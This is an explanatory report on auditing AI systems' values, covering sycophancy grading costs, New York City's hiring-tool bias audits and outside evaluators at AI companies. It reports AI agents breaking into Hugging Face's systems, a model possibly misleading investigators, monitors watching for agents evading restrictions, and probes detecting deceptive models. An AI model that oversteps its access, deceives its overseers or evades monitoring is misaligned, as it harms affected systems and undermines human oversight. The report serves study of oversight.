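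Agreeing with a user once may be reasonable, but agreeing with each of twenty increasingly unlikely claims is sycophancy. To detect this, a grader has to read the whole conversation rather than a single answer, and cheap classifiers can become much less reliable on long texts. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tried wrongly flagged 1.1 per cent of ordinary short prompts but 82 per cent of very long ones. Training another probe on long texts solved most of the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, far more than most conversations, so the effect would probably be smaller in a typical chat.

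Judging values also tends to require slow reasoning, because the grader has to work out what the user wanted, which considerations the model should have raised, and whether it gave each a reasonable weight. OpenAI recommends its reasoning models for subjects too nuanced for small classifiers, but it sometimes has to run them after the answer has been sent.

Blocking an answer also requires a clear limit on what is allowed. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open safety classifier. Its developers wrote a long set of rules with thousands of subcategories and used them to produce training examples, but when the classifier runs, it returns only "safe" or "unsafe" and the most likely category. That is enough for blocking weapons instructions. There is no agreed limit on how much a model should defer to the user, so the operator would have to choose one.

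That choice also depends on which mistakes are worse. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as serious as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and they wanted almost no disruption for ordinary users. An operator can defend a ratio like that for cyberattacks, but would find it much harder to say how many good answers to block to prevent one that is slightly too flattering.

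False alarms would probably be more common as well. An inline value check that wrongly blocked 1 per cent of acceptable answers, which would be a good result for a contested judgement, would block answers about twenty times as often as Anthropic's system flags queries. Blocking is also a poor remedy for most of the faults such a check would catch. A user who asks for an opinion on a business plan, for example, is usually better off with a flattering answer than with none. The system could have the model write a new answer instead, but the user would then have to wait for both answers and the check.

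An inline check is possible where the operator can turn a value into a narrow rule. For example, a company could decide that its chatbot must never claim to be human, and a fast classifier could look for that claim in every answer. OpenAI's use of Safety Reasoner for self-harm also shows that a verdict can guide the response instead of just blocking it. But passing such a check would reveal little about the model's other priorities.

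### How much of the cost could disappear

The figure of $120,000 a day depends on the choice of grader. AI Viewer's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a third-party listing from April 2026, prices the smaller of OpenAI's open models at $0.075 per million input tokens. At that price, grading every conversation for 20 values costs $4,500 a day, and grading 1 per cent costs $45. If one grader judged all 20 values in a single reading, grading everything would cost $225. Judging the values together might reduce accuracy, since the same model applied several policies at once correctly to fewer than half of OpenAI's test texts. OpenAI doesn't report how well the model does with one policy at a time.

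Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the main model, at almost no extra cost. If a probe made the first pass and sent 5 per cent of the illustrative conversations to the 20 graders, even the more expensive graders would cost $6,000 a day instead of $120,000.

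Faster hardware may reduce the delay. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who work for a chip start-up, estimate that their design could return a safety verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than the B300. Nobody has manufactured the chip yet, and the estimate is for a model that screens for unsafe content, a simpler task than assessing a whole conversation.

These savings make cost alone a weak reason not to measure values in a sample of traffic, though it is a better reason not to judge every answer before the user sees it. But the evidence for probes comes from weapons and cyberattacks, where experts can label clear examples. A probe for excessive deference would need similar examples, with labels that people agree on. Running a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a model from its developer usually don't have.

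OpenAI has shown that it will pay for slow monitoring when it considers the risk serious enough. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the work of OpenAI's internal coding agents within 30 minutes of completion, grades the severity of any problem and sends suspicious cases to people. When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added similar monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools, "with significant compute cost", but gave no figure. The monitor looks for misaligned behaviour such as evading restrictions. A company could monitor for flattery or political slant in the same way if it gave those faults the same priority.

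Cheaper graders would still leave open the question of what counts as a fault. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) compared ways of sorting models' refusals by type. A small classifier cost about half a cent per 1,000 refusals, while GPT-4o cost about $10. The classifier agreed with the majority of human labellers about as often as the best language model did, but both agreed only about half the time (52.5 and 52.1 per cent respectively).

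## New York City's bias audits and later audit laws

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under Local Law 144, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only after an independent auditor has examined them, and city rules specify the statistic the auditor must calculate. It measures who gets through a selection process, which is much easier to measure than honesty or deference. The law is a useful test case because the difficulty of defining a chatbot's values can't explain the problems with these audits.

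### Who has to be audited

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city. The law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways a tool can qualify: the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement.

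This definition depends on how the employer uses the software as much as on the software itself. Suppose two companies rent the same program for scoring CVs. One counts the score as half of its decision and the interview and references as a quarter each, so it needs an audit. The other gives all three equal weight, so it doesn't. Each company decides for itself whether its use meets the definition.

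The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. An employer must have a tool audited within the year before using it, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), so continued use requires a new audit every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that a tool will assess them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

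### The impact ratio

The auditor first calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. This is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares it with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a job with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratios are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for women.

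US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 does not adopt this "four-fifths rule," which is a rule of thumb, or any other minimum. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, under city guidance, employers need not act on an audit's outcome. An employer can therefore publish a very low ratio and still comply with the law.

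For tools that give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no, the city replaced the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested how much of this information a job seeker could find a few months after enforcement began. In the study, 155 trained students at Cornell University searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The employers were a random sample from a list mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for lower-paid work. The students recorded anything that looked relevant, and the researchers then removed false positives and asked the employers for corrections.

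Researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and candidate notices from 13, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers in the study that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report is ignoring the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

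Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8. Withholding an audit can be rational, because an employer fined the maximum every day for a year would owe $547,500, while a discrimination case that used the audit as evidence could cost far more. The researchers say their data fit this explanation but can't prove it.

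Gerchick and colleagues later searched for over a year and found many more audits. Their collection runs to early November 2024 and has 44 reports with 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This figure counts audits, while Wright and colleagues' nine in 386 counts individual ratios, so the two can't be compared directly. A full audit can have 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If low ratios turned up at random at the rate Wright and colleagues found, about 42 per cent of full audits would contain at least one. Headlines about "failed audits" and "failed ratios" could therefore give opposite impressions of much the same results.

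### What the fixed formula made possible

Before the law, the public had almost no figures on how these tools treat different groups. The law required every auditor to calculate the same statistic, so Gerchick and colleagues could combine 11 auditors' work in one dataset and catch mistakes. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, yet 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio above 1. The auditors had disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing the highest rate.

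A fixed formula also makes auditing easier to automate. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to run the required tests. They have a product to promote, but they also criticise the law's metrics and data requirements. No firm could sell an equivalent product for value audits today, because each customer would first have to decide what to calculate.

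### Data the formula can't see

The rules specify the calculations but leave many decisions about evidence to others. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the auditor decides how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor may also exclude certain periods from the historical data if the report discloses this. Most employers rent their tools, so they and their auditors usually lack direct access to the system or its training data.

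Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 per cent of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and that several lacked it for far more applicants than they included. To show how much this matters, the researchers calculated the range within which each group's true selection rate could lie:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

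Here a is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s is how many of them the tool selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes it selected them all.

Suppose that 20 more people in the earlier example had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 40/120 (none of them selected) to 60/120 (all selected). With the men's rate still at 0.5, the women's impact ratio would lie between 0.67 and 1.0, so the reported 0.8 is consistent with a clear disadvantage or none at all. Across the audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown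 applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was still 28 per cent.

Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids ratios based on a handful of people, but the applicants it removes from the published results are mostly Indigenous.

The data in an audit may not come from the employer. An auditor can pool records from several companies that use the same tool, or use "test data" if there are too few real records. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the ratios were not a measure of the tool. Gerchick and colleagues also found that reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others probably contained results from the same underlying analysis. An applicant to JetBlue would be unable to tell how much of the audit concerned JetBlue's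 own hiring.

These practices made some of the audits resemble the laboratory studies of chatbots. Although the law required audits of tools in use, it did not ensure that the evidence came from that use.

### A cut-off that nobody uses

The scoring rate has a flaw that better data would not fix. Employers rarely interview everyone above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1 for both groups, which looks fair. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 15 men and five women, the impact ratio for women in interview selection is 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33.

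Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic cutoff and recommend that auditors measure disparities at every point in the distribution of scores. An employer can follow the current rule exactly and still publish an accurate number from which readers learn little about whom it hires.

The yearly schedule was also unreliable. Of the 25 audit reports from 2023, the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13. Some successors used data from the same period as the first report, and without a version number, readers couldn't tell whether the tool had changed between reports. Employers also posted new reports at the old web address, which erased the earlier results unless somebody had saved a copy.

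### Enforcement by complaint

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

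A working hotline would have helped only a little, because candidates who receive no notice have no reason to suspect that the employer used a tool. They are therefore less likely to complain about the employers most likely to be breaking the law.

DCWP checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including issues with the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. DCWP had not used its own formal workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits, so neither count covers employers that published nothing.

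It's unclear whether DCWP could have done much more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller found that the law permits proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely tried it. DCWP blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to check that employers repeat their audits each year and to ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt expect more structured enforcement if the city keeps its promises. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits when employers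 worry about enforcement.

The department as a whole shows signs of change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's alert, tells clients to expect more aggressive enforcement under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, and cites increases in money and staff. The department will have to divide those resources between Local Law 144 and its other work. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study and public report on how automated employment tools affect employees.

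The formula caused only some of these problems. Missing data, employers' discretion over the definition, and an agency that waits for complaints would have weakened any metric. The median cut-off is the clearest example of the city prescribing the wrong thing.

### What a standard for values would need

The table compares what New York specified with what an equivalent chatbot rule might specify, using one form of sycophancy as an example.

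| Element | Local Law 144 | Sycophancy in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Selection or scoring rate by sex and race | Share of cases in which the model drops a correct answer after the user objects |
| Sample | Historical, pooled or test data | Random live conversations from stated dates and a named model version |
| Grader | None needed for selection, since records show who advanced | A fixed model and instructions, with error rates checked against human labels |
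| Threshold | None in the law; 0.8 borrowed from federal practice | A maximum rate, or a maximum rise since the last version |
| Report | Summary on the employer's website, in any format | Counts, dates, versions and grader errors in a machine-readable file |

The first row shows why agreement is hard to reach. Its definition is clear enough to audit, but it leaves out much of the behaviour that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update. A broader definition would include that behaviour but give graders more to disagree about.

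New York's formula could apply more directly to unequal treatment. Suppose an auditor gives a model 100 requests for help with left-wing essays and 100 matching requests for right-wing ones. If the model fully helps with 90 of the first group and 72 of the second, the impact ratio is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8. This test requires agreement only that a model should help both sides about equally often, not on how often it should help with political essays. It also avoids the missing-data problem, because the auditor wrote the requests and knows which side each is on.

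This approach has limits too. With 100 requests on each side, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.92, so the standard would have to require a larger sample for 0.8 to work as a pass mark. A ratio also can't detect a fault that affects everyone equally, so a chatbot that flatters all its users would score a perfect 1.

### The state of standards in late 2026

No existing standard supplies all five rows of the table. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) contrasts AI auditing with finance and healthcare, where auditors have established tools and metrics. It adds that companies often treat documenting an AI system as optional and a waste of time, which leaves auditors without records even when the standard is clear.

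Companies will be able to show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The standards have taken longer than planned, which is one reason the EU postponed the requirements. They are meant to cover matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. A provider could satisfy rules on all of these even if no one had agreed how deferential a chatbot should be.

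In the United States, NIST's AI 800-2 offers guidance on automated benchmark evaluation, in which software puts a fixed set of questions to a model and scores the answers. Following it would make value tests easier to repeat and compare, but it wouldn't solve the problem of live traffic. Rao and colleagues wrote that even common terminology for monitoring after release was still "nascent".

Every Eval Ever, a shared format for evaluation results, addresses the last row. A shared format would have saved Gerchick and colleagues much of the hundreds of hours they spent finding New York's audits and extracting data from them, because the audits came as reports, slides and web pages. But two companies can report sycophancy scores in the same format and still have measured different things.

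### What later laws ask of deployed systems

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring continuous evidence. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime and to check that the system still complies with the Act. The Act lists hiring tools as high-risk, so their providers would have to keep gathering evidence between New York audits.

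The provider does this monitoring, not an outside auditor. Verma and colleagues explain that independent organisations called notified bodies assess some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones, but they do so before the system goes on the market. Article 72 also leaves out most chatbot conversations, because a general-purpose assistant is not high-risk unless its provider intends it for one of the listed uses. The article does not name candour, deference or political balance as things to measure. A provider could fail to comply because of bias in a hiring tool, but not because of flattery in an ordinary conversation.

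The high-risk duties will also start later than planned, in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and in August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and has required them to notify employees when they use AI for covered decisions, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law leaves employers to work out how to detect discrimination, whereas New York City requires them to measure bias but doesn't require any particular result. In December 2025, New York State also wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect alone. This gives employers in the city more reason to act on a bad impact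 ratio, but may also discourage them from publishing it.

A second Illinois measure, SB 315, provides for yearly audits from 2028. Companies replace chatbot models so often that an annual audit like New York's could miss several of them, unless each new version also triggered an audit.

In 2025, California's SB 813 proposed that the state recognise private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. A register might have helped in New York, where Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the auditor in 3.4 per cent of audits. Neither proposal would specify what auditors should measure.

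### Fixing a metric too early

One objection to writing standards now is that they would make poor metrics a legal requirement. New York's experience gives this some support. Researchers proposed alternatives to the city's metrics before enforcement began, but auditors still have to use the median. Nearly every audit also kept to the legal minimum, covering race and sex but not age or disability.

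A measure with a fixed target can also become less reliable once people have a reason to hit that target. Wright and colleagues cite long-standing research showing that this happens when decisions depend on the measure. The risk is greater for chatbots because a company can train a model on the measure itself, as OpenAI did when it used a sycophancy score as a reward for GPT-5.

When a law leaves the metric open, the company under audit or an auditor it pays usually chooses it, so the choice isn't neutral. New York set no rule for an overall verdict, and one auditor declared that tools had "passed" various standards even though demographic data was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything. They could expose the weaknesses of the median because the city had fixed the formula and made the results public.

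The objection is strongest against a single score with a single threshold. It is much weaker against rules on which conversations to sample, which version to name and which grader errors to report, since a better metric would need them too. A regulator could set those rules first and give the metric an expiry date. It could also require companies to keep the sampled conversations securely so that a later auditor could apply a new measure to them, though private chats would then be stored for longer. Until the regulator also set a threshold, the audit rule would not require a company that reported a rise in sycophancy to act on it, just as New York's does not require an employer to act on a bad impact ratio.

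## Outside auditors at AI companies: access, data and money

New York makes employers hire an auditor, but AI companies have mostly decided for themselves whether outsiders may examine their systems, and on what terms. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, the non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

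*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this investigation to argue that nobody has settled how much authority outside auditors should have. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

METR's own account of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), confirms these terms but makes some of them look less restrictive. The first visit was planned for two days, and OpenAI invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. Six of the seven questions closely matched ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the main model either, because the company had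 deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

The investigators also saw evidence that outsiders rarely get. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had selected the transcripts, so the investigators checked whether many were missing. They took 100 random messages between agents and looked for the transcript each came from. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An auditor who relies on a company's sample of chatbot conversations would need a similar check, because the company could leave out embarrassing ones.

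The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned remedies would help. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model made errors that they sometimes missed for a long time. Copies of it made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

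### Levels of access

Researchers usually sort access by how much of the model an auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor sends an input and reads the output. Grey-box access adds some information about how the model produced the output, such as the probability it gave to each word. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's activations or weights.

These levels describe access to a model, but a deployed chatbot also has a system prompt, filters and a store of past conversations. An auditor could have the complete weights and still not know how the product behaves with its users.

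Someone who has only the public product or the API can't reliably see the system prompt or tell when the company changes it. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, it changed the system prompt and then the model. An outsider comparing answers from before and after couldn't have told which change caused a difference. A company can also update a model while keeping the same model name. Outsiders also lack the company's chat logs, and public collections of chats are only a rough substitute. They usually can't read the model's full reasoning either.

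Researchers disagree about how much access auditors need. Goyal and colleagues cite some who consider black-box access the necessary minimum and others who find it insufficient for a rigorous audit. They study how much each additional level of access improves an audit, and whether more data or computing could have the same effect.

### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues simulated three audits. The auditor in each was a probe, a small neural network they trained to reach the audit's conclusion from the information it received. They varied how much of the model the probe had access to, how many queries or transcripts it received, and how many parameters it had, which was their measure of compute. For every combination, they trained the probe 64 times with different random choices and tested it on new cases.

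They then drew curves joining the combinations that gave equal accuracy. For example, if 50 queries with access to the model's internals gave the same accuracy as 500 without it, an auditor could ask for more queries when a company refused that access.

| Audit task | Systems audited | Data | Probe size (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate unequal treatment of two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and compute |
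| Detect a false report of the model's response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Detect a lie | 4 open language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

The first task is close to a New York bias audit. The probe estimates the fairness gap, which is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

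fairness gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

If a classifier approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the gap is 0.15. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little need for anything else.

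In the second task, a dishonest developer receives the auditor's query but reports the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute inputs that reversed the prediction but kept the model's apparent confidence about the same. They scored the probe by the probability that it would rate a random false report more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

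When the probe received only the yes-or-no prediction, it stayed at about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average. Access to the last hidden layer (a stage of the model's internal calculation) added another 0.06, and access to the first added 0.05. The average with full access was therefore only about 0.69, though this includes audits with very little data. In this task, an auditor could not make up for missing access with more data or compute.

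The third task used real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some had received instructions to deceive, and the probe had to identify the lies without seeing those instructions. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, but each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer.

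On average, then, access to the single layer helped more than having thirty times as much data, but results varied by model. Using only the text, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, where more data could make up for missing layers. If a rule set how much access auditors get based on tests of one model, auditors of another could therefore have too little.

The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies that weren't in their training data. With maximum data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by choosing a different answer for a user with harmful intentions, the scores for Llama and Mistral were close to chance. More training data usually lowered the scores on new kinds of lies slightly, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

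All three tasks have counterparts in an audit of values. Measuring political balance resembles measuring the fairness gap, because the slant is in the answers and an auditor can measure it better by asking more questions. Giving auditors a better-behaved version of a model than customers get would resemble the swap in the second task. Checking whether a model believes what it tells a user is closer to the third.

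These comparisons are only suggestive. The classifiers in the first two tasks were trained on artificial data and take five numbers as input, so they are far simpler than a chatbot. Probe size is also a narrow measure of compute, since the METR investigation used most of its compute to read transcripts. The data in the first two tasks are queries that the auditor sends, and none of the three audits uses production traffic, though Goyal and colleagues say researchers could add deployment logs to the framework as another resource.

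### Assurance that expires

Access also affects how confident an auditor can be that the company hasn't hidden something. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies. As the levels rise, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and move from reporting mostly on a particular system to examining the whole organisation.

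AAL-1 is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models. For the leading companies, the paper sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal, in which auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The investigators at OpenAI were far from that level. They noticed no sign that anyone had redacted the transcripts, but otherwise had only OpenAI's assurance that no one had.

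The proposal also addresses delay, warning that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. Each finding should therefore come with the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when they no longer apply.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends three kinds of review to keep the evidence current. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance, do extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as the API's behaviour and the system's configuration. For a value audit, the monitoring would have to cover the company's own chatbot as well as the API.

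Much of this is still a proposal, and some of its contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments. Research on auditing complete AI systems is also at an early stage. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents for audits that examine how the parts of a system work together or with their surroundings. They found 58, of which 65.5 per cent propose or outline an audit instead of applying an existing method.

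Nearly three-quarters of the audits reviewed use an internal approach, and fewer than 5 per cent refer to an established standard or certification. Some also fail to distinguish the model from the system. One audit of software for diagnosing skin cancer, for example, was described as an assessment of the systems but measured only how accurately the models classified images. The review's searches ended in November 2024, so it doesn't cover later changes in practice.

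### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same that month. These embedded evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees, so they could follow a model through training and question the staff who make decisions about it.

Anthropic named its first evaluator six days later. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The arrangement is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*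 reports that Anthropic promised to announce more evaluators within weeks.

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property.

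OpenAI denies the allegations and says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. According to thezvi's newsletter article *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. But evaluators who rely on interviews need employees to feel free to talk, and the three warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues more cautious.

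Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. It includes intermediate model versions, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

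Apollo's assessment is the most clearly defined. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI has put forward four claims for Apollo to assess:

- training did not encourage such behaviour;
- strong tests do not provoke it;
- models have not attempted it in internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

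An auditor can test claims like these because evidence could contradict them. A company could make a similar claim about its model's values, such as a maximum rate of sycophancy, and let an auditor check it against live conversations.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

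Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

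The lack of production traffic is a more serious gap for an audit of values. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. The list of resources doesn't mention ChatGPT users' conversations, although the training data may contain some. Anthropic's description of Accenture's work doesn't mention users' conversations either. Outsiders appear to have come closest in Anthropic's earlier pilot, where METR and two universities received results but no conversations.

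So the embedded evaluators may get deep access to evidence that is less useful for a value audit. Model weights would not help much in counting how often a chatbot flatters its users. Internal access would help more with other questions, such as whether a company trained its model to score well on a particular sycophancy test.

### Who pays, and what else they need

On the day Anthropic announced its choice of Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings.

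Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. Anthropic (2025) had announced a partnership the previous December that created an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and promised training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture employees. If Faculty reported a serious fault in Claude, the report could harm a product that Accenture, its parent company, helps customers adopt. Readers would therefore have good reason to want another evaluator to check Faculty's findings, though this doesn't show that they will be biased.

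Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic says the work is important and urgent enough to justify this, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, a combined average of at least $400 million a year. Few non-profits could match that, so a rule against such payments might keep evaluators independent but leave them unable to do much of the work.

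METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic says it is discussing a role for METR at METR's own expense. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR takes no payment, but it does accept free use of companies' models. It estimates that the investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth in six days, and OpenAI raised METR's usage limits tenfold so that METR could process the transcripts in time. Without such help, an evaluator would have had to read far less or find another way to pay.

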